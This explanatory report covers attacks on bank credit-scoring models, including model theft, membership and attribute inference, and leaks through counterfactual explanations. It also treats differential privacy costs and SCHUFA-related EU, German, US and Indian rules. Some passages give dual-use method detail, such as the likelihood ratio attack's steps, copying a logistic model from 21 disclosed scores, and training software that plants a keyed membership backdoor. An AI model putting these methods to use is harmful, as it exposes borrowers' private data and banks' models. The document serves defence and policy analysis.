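An honest visitor comparing loans can look like a thief, for example by trying €8,000, then €9,000, then €8,500, which halves the range. A better warning sign is a change in something that should stay the same, like a date of birth or the age of a bank account. Suppose the bank's system flags 90% of 20 thieves and 1% of the 300,000 other visitors. More than 99% of the 3,018 flagged people would be honest, so the bank should ask them to log in rather than block them.

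Partner contracts suit brokers and comparison sites, because the bank knows who they are. A contract can forbid invented queries, require a client's consent for each real one, and let the bank inspect the partner's records or suspend its connection. The bank could also compare a partner's queries with its completed applications. If a broker sends 900 queries and 30 applications, the bank has reason to ask why, though he may simply have cautious clients. Suspending him during an investigation would deprive blameless clients of a route to a loan. Contracts don't bind anonymous visitors to the checker, so identity checks and coarse answers are better protection against them.

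Another defence is a watermark, a pattern of unusual answers that a copy would inherit and the owner could later recognise. Aïvodji and colleagues note that this works only if the thief lets others query the copy. A competitor would probably use the copy internally, and a fraud ring has strong reason to keep it secret.

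## Inference of customer data: what a credit model reveals about its borrowers

A credit model's answers, which can let a thief copy the model, can also expose the people whose loans the bank trained it on. Membership inference reveals whether a person's record was in the training data. A debt collector might use it to find out which bank lends to a woman who owes him money. If he tests her record twice, once labelled "repaid" and once labelled "defaulted", he may also learn how the loan ended. He might use attribute inference to work out what she earns.

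The harm from membership inference depends on who is in the training data. A loan from a large bank is fairly ordinary, and the credit bureau already reports it to other lenders. But if the bank trained a model only on customers who had fallen behind on payments, membership would reveal that a person was in financial trouble.

The survey of financial AI by Zeng and colleagues sorts attacks into 17 types. It does not include inference of customer data among them, and it covers privacy only where it affects the other attacks. Much of the evidence on this kind of inference comes from general research on machine learning.

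### A leak or a good guess

An attacker can guess correctly about a customer even if the model leaks nothing about her. Suppose the bank's model gives a high risk score to anyone with five recent loan applications, because many such people have defaulted. Someone who knows that his neighbour has made five applications can guess that she will struggle to repay. His guess would be just as good if the bank had never lent to her.

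In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) separate leaks about people in the training data from patterns in the wider population by comparing an attacker's success on those people with his success on others from the same population. If he guesses a missing fact correctly for 70% of borrowers in the data and 67% of similar people outside it, the leak is three percentage points. They also considered comparing him with someone who makes the best possible guess without the model, but preferred the first measure because the second would count a real pattern in the population as a leak.

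A customer may dislike both kinds of guess, but they need different remedies. Removing her record from the training data would eliminate the three points but not the 67%, which the bank can reduce only by revealing less of what the model has learned about people in general.

### The simplest test

Models usually make fewer mistakes on the records they learned from than on new ones. The simplest membership test therefore guesses "member" whenever the model is right about a person. It is correct about a member when the model is right, and about a non-member when the model is wrong. With equal numbers of both, its accuracy is

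½ × training accuracy + ½ × (1 − test accuracy) = ½ + ½ × (training accuracy − test accuracy).

According to Ghamizi and colleagues, the random forest that BGL BNP Paribas used for overdraft requests correctly classified 99% of its training requests and 80% of its test requests. With that gap of 0.19, the membership test would be right 59.5% of the time. This result is only calculated from the published figures, and nobody has reported running the test on BGL's system.

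The test would be almost useless for finding borrowers, even though a figure of 59.5% suggests a moderate leak. It would label 99% of members and 80% of non-members as members. If an attacker tried it on 10,000 people, 500 of whom were in the data, it would flag 495 members and 7,600 non-members. About 6% of the flagged people would be members, compared with 5% of the whole list.

The attacker also has to know the correct answer, which for a loan means whether the person repaid. Anyone who knows that usually already knows that the person borrowed. The attacker could instead use whether the person repaid another lender's loan, but she may have repaid one loan and not the other.

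### Comparing the model with reference models

A better test accounts for some people being easier to predict than others. A model may give a civil servant with large savings a high probability of repayment even if it wasn't trained on her record. To find out whether her record affected the prediction, the attacker has to estimate what the model would have predicted without it.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, do this with a method called the likelihood ratio attack. Applied to a borrower, it has four steps:

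1. The attacker collects records similar to the bank's and trains many reference models, half with her record and half without it.
2. He notes the probability p that each one gives to the correct answer, and converts it to ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1.
3. He fits one bell curve to the results from models trained with her record, and another to the rest.
4. He queries the bank's model and checks which curve makes its answer more likely.

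Suppose a self-employed diver defaulted on a loan. Reference models trained without her record estimate her probability of default at around 6%, and those trained with it at around 12%. The bank's model gives 11%. If both curves have a standard deviation of 0.2 on the converted scale, this result is about 200 times as likely if her record was in the data than if it was not. If one in 100 people like her had borrowed from the bank, the chance that she did would rise from 1% to about 68%. For a borrower with thousands of very similar borrowers in the data, the two curves would almost coincide and the attacker would learn almost nothing.

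Carlini and colleagues tested several attacks on a model that classifies photographs. An attack's false-positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly classifies as members, and its true-positive rate is the share of members it correctly identifies.

| Attack | Average accuracy | True-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Guess "member" if the model's error is small | 59.4% | 0.0% |
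| An older attack that concentrates on unusual records | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| Likelihood ratio attack | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The first attack had almost the same average accuracy as the calculation for BGL's forest, but it could not reliably identify any members. Only 48% of the photographs it rated most likely to be members actually were. It was much better at recognising non-members. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) reports that most attacks using one threshold for every record have the same weakness, because they confuse easy non-members with difficult members.

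Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend judging an attack by its true-positive rate when false positives are very rare. Suppose one attack identifies 300 of the invented bank's 300,000 borrowers with certainty and guesses at random about the rest, while another is right about any given borrower 50.05% of the time. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first harms anyone.

The likelihood ratio attack takes a lot of preparation. For the photographs, Carlini and colleagues trained 256 reference models. In a version that needs less computation, the attacker trains all the reference models in advance without the target's record, then checks whether the real model is unusually confident about her. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this version found at most a fifth fewer members than the full attack.

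An outsider would still struggle to use this attack on a bank, because it requires a score from the model and the customer's complete record, including features from the credit bureau and the bank's own files. Someone with that much information about a customer is often an insider or a business partner.

### Leaks through explanations

An attacker who cannot see scores might use the bank's explanations. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022) tested an attack that needs only a refused application and one counterfactual explanation, and measures the distance between them. *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models* (2023) explains that training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records. A person whose record was used in training should therefore need a larger change to win approval than a similar person whose record was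 not.

The attack does not require the correct label, so the attacker does not need to know whether the person repaid. At the invented bank, however, it could reveal only past borrowers whom the current model would refuse, because approved applicants get no counterfactual. That group probably includes many people who defaulted.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the attack on the HELOC credit records. They gave 5,000 records to the model's owner and another 5,000 to the attacker, who used them to train reference models. Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on HELOC with mostly different explanation methods in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*. In the table, the AUC measures how well the attack ranks members above non-members. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 and find 1% of members.

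| Study | How the method builds an explanation | AUC | Members found at a false-positive rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Smallest change, found from the model's gradient | 0.583 | 1.4% |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Random search around the application | 0.503 | 3.7% |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Realistic example from a generative model | 0.679 | 5.1% |
| Babaei and colleagues | Smallest change, found from the model's gradient | 0.472 | 0.4% |
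| Babaei and colleagues | Several varied changes | 0.471 | 0.6% |
| Babaei and colleagues | Values borrowed from a similar approved person | 0.482 | 1.0% |
| Babaei and colleagues | A real record from the training data | 0.481 | 1.5% |

The 2026 results are close to chance and cast doubt on the first row, since both studies tested that method. They don't contradict the strongest result, because Babaei and colleagues did not test the generative model. In that strongest result, members' explanations were closer than non-members', the opposite of what the theory predicted, and Pawelczyk and colleagues reversed the test to match. They suggest that generative models tend to produce examples near their training records. This is plausible, but an attacker would have to work out the right direction in advance, perhaps from reference models.

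Babaei and colleagues describe a test that treats a large distance as a sign of non-membership, the reverse of the original theory. If they ran it that way, that could explain why their AUCs on HELOC fall slightly below 0.5. Reversing the test would raise them to 0.53 at most, so the leak would still be small.

Even the best attack in the table would be wrong about most of the people it identified as being in the training data. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 refused applicants, of whom 1,000 are in the training data. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack would correctly identify 51 of the 1,000 and wrongly identify 90 other people.

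Babaei and colleagues also designed an attack that never queries the model. The attacker collects explanations the bank has given to many applicants and checks whether a target's record lies unusually close to them. This also requires a few hundred records from similar people for comparison. On HELOC, the attack found 4.7% of members at a 1% false-positive rate when the explanations were real training records, and 1.9% when they included values taken from a similar person. It did no better than chance with the two explanation methods that only adjust the applicant's own values.

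A bank should not show one customer's record to another, regardless of how often the attack succeeds. An explanation such as "you would have got the loan with an income of €3,400" appears much safer, because it doesn't have to copy anything from another borrower's record.

The attack also weakens as the training data grows. On census income data with about 200,000 records, its AUC never exceeded 0.513 with any of the four methods. The invented bank trains on 300,000 loans, so this result is probably a better guide than the one from HELOC's 10,000 records. For large datasets, the attack worked best with 5,000 to 10,000 explanations. A broker with 400 clients a year, half of them refused, would need at least 25 years to collect that many.

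### Attacks on synthetic loan records

Babaei and colleagues adapted their attack from research on synthetic data, which are records that a program generates to resemble real ones. The invented bank might send synthetic loans to a software developer to avoid sharing its customers' files. But if the program has memorised some customers' loans, the synthetic loans will cluster around those real ones.

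*MIA-EPT* (2025) describes a way to detect whether a person's record was used to train a generator of synthetic data. The attacker uses the synthetic records to train a set of small models, each of which predicts one column from the others, and then applies them to the person's real record. If they predict her income, loan purpose and debts with unusually small errors, her record may have been in the training data. Another model, trained on generators whose training records the attacker knows, converts the pattern of errors into a membership score.

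Ward and Wang (2025), in *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models*, compared many such attacks across generators and types of data. No attack was always the best, and combinations were more reliable than any single attack. A bank that tests its synthetic loans with only one attack could therefore miss a leak that another would find.

### Working out a missing fact

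Attribute inference from a trained model is often called model inversion. In an early version, Fredrikson and colleagues used a model trained on medical records to infer a patient's genotype from the rest of her record. They published further work on model inversion in 2015, and Anley reports in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* that the security firm NCC Group has reproduced results from that work.

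In the medical version, the attacker enters every possible value of the missing fact into the model and compares each output with the outcome he already knows. He gives more weight to values that are common in the population, then picks the most likely one.

The attack can be very accurate if the attacker knows the person's exact score. Suppose a broker's file lists everything about the invented bank's refused applicant except her income, and shows that her estimated probability of default was 11%. The attacker enters different incomes into the model, adjusting the debt ratio each time. An income of €3,000 gives 11% and €3,400 gives just under 10%, so she earns about €3,000. The attack works equally well on someone whose record was never in the training data, because the leak comes from the person's score. The bank can prevent it by keeping exact scores out of files that others can read.

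Yeom and colleagues calculated how much more attribute inference reveals about people in the training data than about others. Suppose the invented bank trains a model to predict the overdraft limits that its staff set by hand. The model's typical error is €100 for customers in the training data and €200 for others. An attacker knows everything about a customer, including her true limit, except whether she supports a child, which half of customers do. The table applies their formula to this case.

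| Effect of a child on the predicted limit | Correct guesses about people in the data | Correct guesses about others | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | 54.0% | 52.0% | 2 points |
| €200 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 15 points |
| €1,000 | 100% | 99.4% | 0.6 points |

If a fact about a borrower hardly affects the model's prediction, an attacker learns little about anyone. If the fact has a very large effect, the attacker can work it out for almost everyone, so being in the training data adds hardly any risk. Being in the training data adds the most risk when the effect is between these extremes.

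An attacker can also use a membership test to infer an attribute such as income. He completes the target's record with each possible income band, runs the test on every version, and keeps the one classified as training data. Yeom and colleagues found that this method could beat the earlier attack by a wide margin when a model had much larger errors on new records than on its training data. Measures against membership inference therefore also help against this form of attribute inference.

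### Cheaper defences

A lender can often reduce overfitting, the tendency of a model to fit its training records much better than new ones, without harming honest applicants. If BGL had used simpler trees that classified 83% of training requests and still 80% of test requests correctly, the simplest membership test would have been right only 51.5% of the time. A lender should check the gap between training and test accuracy anyway, because a large one often means the model has learned coincidences.

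A small gap between a model's accuracy on training data and on new data does not guarantee privacy, because the gap is an average. In the experiments on photographs, two models had perfect training accuracy, but one classified about 90% of new images correctly and the other about 65%. The likelihood ratio attack could more easily identify training images with confidence in the first model, despite its smaller gap.

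Dishonest training software could also build a hidden leak into the model. Yeom and colleagues showed how it could add disguised copies of the training records, with features and labels that depend on a secret key. Anyone with the key could then test whether a person was in the training data by querying the model with that person's disguised records and checking for the secret labels. With ten copies of each record and yes-or-no labels, someone who was not in the data would match all ten by chance about once in 1,000 tries. The model would behave normally for everyone else. It needs enough capacity to memorise the copies, so a logistic regression with 21 numbers could not do this for 300,000 borrowers, but a large neural network might.

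Using fewer features also helps protect borrowers' data. In tests on artificial data, Pawelczyk and colleagues found that their attack on logistic regression grew stronger as the number of features rose from 100 to several thousand. With neural networks, a larger network made the attack much stronger when there were 150 features, but not when there were 50. The invented bank's model has 20 features, which already offers some protection. Dropping more features could hurt applicants whose reliability shows in only one of them, such as a long record of rent payments.

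Coarser answers slow down model theft, and they also hide the exact scores an attacker needs for the likelihood ratio attack and for working out a borrower's income.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Unlike these defences, differential privacy limits what a future attack could achieve. It adds randomness to training so that no single record can change the result much. A common method caps how far each record can move the model's weights and then adds random noise.

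Let S and S′ be two sets of training data that differ in one person's record, and let A be the training method. A satisfies differential privacy if, for every set of possible models Y,

Pr[A(S) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(S′) ∈ Y] + δ.

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy. δ (delta) is a very small allowance for cases in which the limit fails.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let Y be all the models that would lead an attacker's test to call a certain woman a member. If her record is in the data, the probability of getting such a model is the test's true-positive rate. If someone else's record takes its place, the probability is the false-positive rate. Therefore

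true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

The table ignores δ and sets the false-positive rate at 0.1%.

| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 8 | No useful limit |

At an ε of 8, the formula gives 298%, so it guarantees nothing. Real attacks may still fall far short of these maximums, so a model with a high ε can be hard to attack in practice.

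Suppose the invented bank uses an ε of 1 and operates in a country with ten million adults. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker could correctly identify at most about 815 of its 300,000 borrowers and would wrongly name 9,700 other people, so more than nine in ten of the names would be wrong.

The guarantee covers explanations only if the bank produces them from the private model alone. If the bank trains the model privately but uses real customers' records to explain refusals, those records can leak through the explanations. The guarantee also doesn't prevent accurate guesses, such as an estimate of an applicant's income based on her exact score.

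### Who pays for the noise

Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that private training is known to reduce accuracy significantly, even on fairly simple tasks. They add that it could move the decision boundary, so that refused applicants would have to make larger changes. They do not measure either effect on credit data.

A simplified calculation shows why small groups of borrowers could lose more. Suppose the invented bank estimates default rates for 20 overlapping groups, one based on each feature, and adds noise to the number of defaults in each. One borrower could belong to all 20 groups, so the bank has to divide an ε of 1 among them, 0.05 for each. The standard method then adds noise with a standard deviation of about 28 defaults to every group, whatever its size. The last column is based on a true default rate of 9%, just below the bank's threshold of 10%.

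| Borrowers in the group | Typical noise in the default rate | Chance that the rate appears to exceed 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9.4 points | 43% |
| 3,000 | 0.94 points | 11% |
| 30,000 | 0.09 points | Practically zero |

A credit model also learns about small groups from other borrowers, so the effect in practice could be smaller. But the noise must be large enough to hide one person, and one person matters more in a group of 300 than in a group of 30,000. Borrowers with unusual records, like the diver, are the easiest to identify and the most likely to lose accurate decisions when the bank protects them.

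Raising ε to 8 would cut the chance of a wrong estimate for the group of 300 from 43% to 15%, but the bank would give up any useful guarantee against confident identification.

Retraining makes the choice of ε harder because it reuses the same records. If a bank trains a new model every quarter on the last three years of data, each loan helps to train 12 models. An attacker who saved answers from all 12 could combine them, and under the basic composition rule the models' ε values add up. Twelve models with an ε of 1 each have a total ε of 12, which guarantees nothing at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

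To keep the total at 1, the bank would have to add 12 times as much noise to each model. A group of 3,000 borrowers with a true default rate of 9% would then have a 44% chance of appearing too risky at each retraining. If the bank retrained once a year instead, that chance would fall to 30%, but people who had become safe borrowers could wait up to a year before the model reflected the change.

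## Explaining decisions and securing the model: SCHUFA and the law

Several defences against model theft and inference depend on telling applicants less, but the law limits how much a lender can hold back. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, has argued over that limit with campaigners, consumers and courts for years. By its own count, it holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country. Germans encounter its checks even when they open a current account or sign a mobile phone contract, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report from vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations.

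SCHUFA's older scores use about 250 criteria, and the company treated the calculation as a trade secret, according to the German news article *Neuer Schufa-Score*. In April 2022, SCHUFA explained which factors counted but withheld the formula, officially to prevent manipulation (Basic Thinking, *Score-Simulator*, 2022). Later that year, it published a simulator that showed in seven steps how the most important factors affect a person's rating.

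### An attempt to rebuild the score from outside

In February 2018 two non-profit groups, Open Knowledge Foundation Germany and AlgorithmWatch, started a campaign called OpenSCHUFA to reconstruct SCHUFA's secret scoring formula. *OpenSCHUFA* asked people in Germany to order a free copy of their SCHUFA record and upload it to a donation platform with some demographic details.

*We crack the Schufa, the German credit scoring* (Open Knowledge Foundation, 2018) reports more than 8,000 requests to SCHUFA in the first week. After ten months, Open Knowledge Foundation (2018) counted 100,000 requests to companies of all kinds for personal data, including more than 30,000 to SCHUFA. More than 3,000 people donated the record they received.

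Journalists at Spiegel Online and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed about 2,000 of the records, and AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box* summarises their findings. Some people had rather poor ratings although SCHUFA held no negative information about them. In one case, two versions of the score differed by up to 10%, and some companies still used the older version. An article in the AI Incident Database adds that older people, women and those who rarely moved house scored better.

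The volunteers selected themselves, and people who suspected a bad score had more reason to take part. The journalists therefore couldn't estimate how many Germans had an unexplained poor rating, though they could show that such cases existed. The differences by age and sex are weaker evidence, because the older volunteers may have been unusual in other ways.

The campaign did not recover the formula. Its method resembled model theft in that it collected many people's data and scores, but the volunteers could not choose their queries as a thief would. An additive formula with 250 criteria has 251 unknowns, so 2,000 records might have been enough to solve it if the campaigners had known the value of each criterion in each record. *Algorithms in the Spotlight*, a handbook chapter about Spiegel's part in the project, explains that outsiders did not know which data entered the score or with what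 weight.

### A score with published points

SCHUFA introduced a new score on March 17, 2026. It awards points on 12 criteria, for a total between 100 and 999. Consumers and companies now see the same number for the first time, and SCHUFA calls it the first completely transparent credit score in the world.

PwC Legal gives the points for the most heavily weighted criterion, payment disruptions such as defaults and debt collection. The last column below shows the total if a person also earns the maximum of 735 points from the other 11 criteria.

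| Payment history | Points for this criterion | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| No disruption | 264 | 999 |
| Disruption settled two years ago | 152 | 887 |
| Disruption settled one year ago | 135 | 870 |
| Disruption just settled | 100 | 835 |
| Disruption still unsettled | SCHUFA calculates no score | None |

A published table like this makes attribute inference easier. A landlord who sees a score of 900 can tell that the tenant has no payment disruption on file, because nobody with one can score above 887. This inference helps the tenant, but the same arithmetic could also reveal unfavorable information.

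SCHUFA cited the danger of manipulation in 2022, but secrecy no longer protects the new score from it. Bethmann, in *Schufa startet Transparenz-Offensive nach Kritik*, reports that people can simulate how a new loan would change their score, and so manage it actively. The remaining protection is mostly that banks, card companies and other partners report the data to SCHUFA, so a person cannot simply state a better value, the way she can state a higher income on a loan application.

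She can still game some criteria. An old credit card earns points for its age, so she might keep one she never uses, even though this does not make her more likely to repay. A fraud ring could do the same with many identities, but it would have to wait years for the cards to age. By contrast, participants in the Kenyan experiment, where hiding the rule reduced gaming, could change their phone use within a week.

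Complaints have continued even though SCHUFA now publishes the points. vzbv examined cases that consumer advice centres recorded between March and May 2026, but these were striking cases, so they can't be used to judge how common the problems are. One man had more than €300,000 in readily available money and no debts, yet scored 695. If he had no payment disruptions, he lost 304 points on the other 11 criteria. Someone who had just settled a default but earned full points on the other criteria would score 140 points more than he did.

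Other people lost points after moving house or switching to a cheaper provider, and some felt forced to consider their score when choosing contracts. Publishing a scoring rule burdens honest people in this way, because they give up savings to protect their scores. Several people also asked SCHUFA why their rating had fallen and got only a general description of the method.

Most companies still rely on the older scores. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that about 25% of the companies that used its industry scores now use the new score, and SCHUFA expects about half to do so by the end of 2026. A bank can generally switch only after notifying its supervisor and getting approval. SCHUFA plans to retire the old scores by the end of 2028, according to UA.News' *Schufa to update old credit scores under new data protection rules* (2026), which cites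 Der Spiegel.

### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. SCHUFA supplies a score and leaves the decision to the bank, so it was unclear whether the restriction applied to SCHUFA.

On December 7, 2023, the European Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that is decisive for someone else's choice, such as whether to grant a loan (summarised by the law firm Heuking, 2026). Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, a law with safeguards authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented.

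The ruling extends the duty to explain beyond the lender. If the invented bank refused everyone below a certain SCHUFA score, an applicant could demand an explanation from SCHUFA. If the score were instead one of 20 features and rarely changed the outcome, her claim would be against the bank, whose own model made the decision.

### What an applicant must learn

A second case, C-203/22, settled what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her insufficiently creditworthy. Yet the information the bureau sent her indicated very good credit standing. The bureau said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and claimed trade secrecy when she asked for more information.

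An expert appointed by a court in Vienna wanted the bureau to hand over her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges that earned the same value. He also wanted a list of scores that the bureau had calculated with the same rule over about a year, so that she could check this information. Someone trying to steal the model could use such a list to train a copy.

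The European Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on February 27, 2025, gives people a right to an explanation but requires less disclosure than the expert called for. The company must explain, briefly and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person understands which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation does not meet this duty, because few people could understand either.

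The Court added that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, a kind that a thief can use to copy a model. The Court did not require disclosure of the exact weights, which would let a thief copy a logistic regression without sending any queries.

The words "actually applied" also limit what a bank can do to confuse a thief. If the invented bank told its applicant that she needed an income of €3,700 when €3,400 would be enough, it would be describing a threshold it does not use.

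### Who decides what stays secret

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant receives. The Court also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because the authority or court must weigh each case separately.

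Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it. A bank's legal claim to its model therefore depends partly on its security. A bank whose eligibility checker returns exact scores and has no query limit would probably struggle to convince a court that it had taken reasonable steps, since 21 queries could reveal its whole logistic model.

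Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied these principles on October 21, 2026, in four cases against SCHUFA. It overturned rulings in the consumers' favour because the lower court had not established that the scores significantly influenced a contract decision. But it also made this influence easier to prove, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026). If a consumer shows that SCHUFA sent her score to a company and that the company turned her down around the same time, courts presume that the score was decisive.

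*Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026) explains that SCHUFA can rebut the presumption. SCHUFA could presumably do this by showing, for example, that a bank refused the loan because of the applicant's income. The four consumers must now return to the lower court. If that court finds that they have a right to an explanation, the tables of scores and probabilities that SCHUFA sent them in 2023 will not be enough.

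### Germany's scoring law

From November 20, 2026, a new provision of Germany's data-protection act, section 37a, goes further. It covers credit bureaus and also companies that calculate their own scores to decide on contracts, so it would apply to the invented bank if it operated in Germany. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026) requires the company to tell a person on request:

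- which of her data and which criteria it used;
- how it weighted the criteria that influenced the score most;
- how meaningful her particular score is as a prediction;
- the score itself and who received it.

The provision grants this right whether or not the application is refused. The company must answer within the GDPR's usual one-month deadline, which it can extend in difficult cases, and must keep the necessary information for a year.

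A fraud ring could use this right to copy the bank's logistic regression model. If 21 members each applied for a loan and then asked for their data and score, the ring could work out the model from the 21 replies, provided the records were varied enough and the scores were exact and came from the same version of the model. Nobody would have to send a false application, and the bank's limit of three queries a month would not prevent this, because each member needs only one.

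The bank could weaken this attack by rounding the scores it discloses. Section 37a requires it to disclose the scores it has calculated but does not specify the number of decimal places, so courts may have to decide whether "11%" is enough when the model produced 11.27%. A model with more unknowns also protects the bank, because the ring would need hundreds of members instead of 21, but such a model is harder to explain to an honest applicant.

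Section 37a also bars scores from using age, sex, name, address, social network data, payments into and out of bank accounts, and sensitive categories of data such as health. The ban on addresses would hinder the insider who relabels loans from one district, because the model could not use location directly. But the model could still pick up some of the same pattern from other features that differ between districts.

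The ban on account payments removes some of the bank's best protection against false applications. The invented bank's overdraft records and its view of customers' salary deposits both rely on payments, so it probably could not use either in a score. It might still check stated income against the account separately, since the ban covers data used to produce the score, but that distinction is untested.

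The industry association Bitkom (2026) objected during the drafting that a blanket ban on using address and account data would endanger established methods of fraud prevention and also harm consumers. Bitkom has an interest in the outcome because it represents companies that would have to change their systems. Still, the objection has some merit for lenders, because applicants cannot easily falsify these data.

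Applicants can also contest a decision, state their case and have a person decide. If 5% of the 100,000 people the invented bank refuses each year did so, and each review took 30 minutes, the reviews would take 2,500 staff hours a year. Reviewers could correct the model's mistakes about honest applicants, but forgers would also get a second chance at approval.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

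US law requires less detail about the individual case. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. It is not enough to say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The lender generally must notify her within 30 days of receiving a complete application.

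The regulation's sample form includes reasons such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The invented bank's applicant would learn from this that her income counted against her, but not whether she needed €3,050 or €4,000 a month. Someone trying to steal the model would likewise learn which features matter and in which direction, but would still have to find the decision boundary.

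### The EU's duty to secure the model

The EU's AI Act adds a duty to protect the model itself. It classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness or produce their credit scores as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. The credit model is therefore high-risk, but the software that compares an applicant's payslips for signs of forgery may not be. The Act covers only AI systems, so it is less clear whether it applies to a simple points score.

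The EU postponed the start of the duties for these systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. They fall mainly on the provider, which is the bank if it builds its own model and the vendor if the bank buys one.

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack on AI. The wording covers some of the four threats more clearly than others.

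| Threat | Matching term in Article 15(5) | Where the fit is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Data poisoning | A ring that repays small loans creates records that are all true |
| Adversarial applications | Adversarial examples, or model evasion | A forged payslip makes the model score a false income correctly |
| Model theft | Confidentiality attacks | The article does not name model theft, and each query may be permitted |
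| Inference of customer data | Confidentiality attacks | Some inferences work equally well on people outside the training data |

The article also covers poisoning of pre-trained components, which matters if a bank builds on another company's language model. Its general sentence about third parties fits insiders poorly, because an employee who edits labels is not a third party and is often authorized to open the records. The sentence on data poisoning has no such limit, so the bank would be unwise to ignore insiders.

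Article 15(5) sets no numerical standard, so a bank could not tell from it whether an attack success rate of 8.45%, the figure from the BGL BNP Paribas experiment, is acceptable. Because the measures have to suit the risks, the bank will need to record which attacks it tested, what it found and why it accepted the remaining risk. Adversarial testing is useful evidence for this if it includes attacks that the bank's own software would not reject.

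A bank must still explain its model when it secures it. A German bank that stopped answering requests to prevent model theft would break section 37a. It has to protect the model in ways that leave honest applicants' rights intact, such as verifying who makes each request and looking for groups of accounts that make requests together.

### What supervisors expect

US supervisors rely on guidance rather than a comparable legal duty. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced their 2011 model-risk guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

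The guidance recommends testing a model before use, having independent experts challenge it, comparing its predictions with real outcomes and monitoring it afterwards. These steps are meant to catch models that are wrong or misused, and they catch some attacks only incidentally. Comparing predicted and actual defaults would reveal poisoning that made the invented bank's model wrong about everyone, but would probably miss 50 fraudulent loans among 100,000. A bank could add adversarial testing to its usual tests and leave the rest of the process unchanged.

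The guidance covers conventional models and most older forms of AI but excludes generative AI and AI agents. If a language model reads payslips and passes the income to a credit model, the guidance covers only the credit model. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), from one of the three regulators, also withdraws 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models. It says the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including the excluded kinds.

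By October 2026, the three US agencies were asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed models, what limits they place on AI agents and how they can shut them down, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times. Euro-zone supervisors asked banks to map where they and their suppliers use AI. British authorities encouraged the largest banks to prepare recovery systems separate from their main technology, but intended to work with the industry instead of adding requirements.

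These questions mostly concern hacking and autonomous agents. The European Central Bank, for example, gave lenders until the end of October to plan for cyberattacks that use AI. Of the reported questions, the one about mapping AI use is most closely related to the four threats, because a bank cannot test a supplier's model if it does not know the supplier is running one.

India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, has published more specific guidelines for auditing AI security. They call for adversarial testing and checks for model tampering, the Indian newspaper Mint reported in November 2026. The guidelines sort systems into four levels of risk. Low-risk systems can undergo self-assessment, high-risk systems need periodic independent audits, and critical systems also need continuous monitoring.

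The guidelines list data poisoning and prompt injection among the risks of generative AI and agents. A bank that uses a language model to read loan documents would therefore find the guidelines more directly useful than the US guidance, which excludes such models.

CERT-In also requires a bank to keep logs for 180 days and report qualifying incidents within six hours. For a credit model, 180 days may be too short. If a fraudulent borrower stops paying in the eighth month, the bank will already have deleted the queries that could show how he prepared his application. Keeping logs for three years would cover more defaults, but it would also leave more customer data for someone to steal.

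In the same month, CERT-In warned of attacks on banks and digital lenders by a group it calls Crafty Falcon. The group uses AI tools to find weaknesses in the software connections through which lenders pay out loans, then tries to send itself money. It sometimes tests a connection with a transfer of one rupee. Adversarial training of the credit model would not stop these attacks, because thieves who can order a payment themselves don't need a loan approval. The bank has to secure the payment connection, for example by replacing exposed access keys and blocking any payout that does not match an approved loan.
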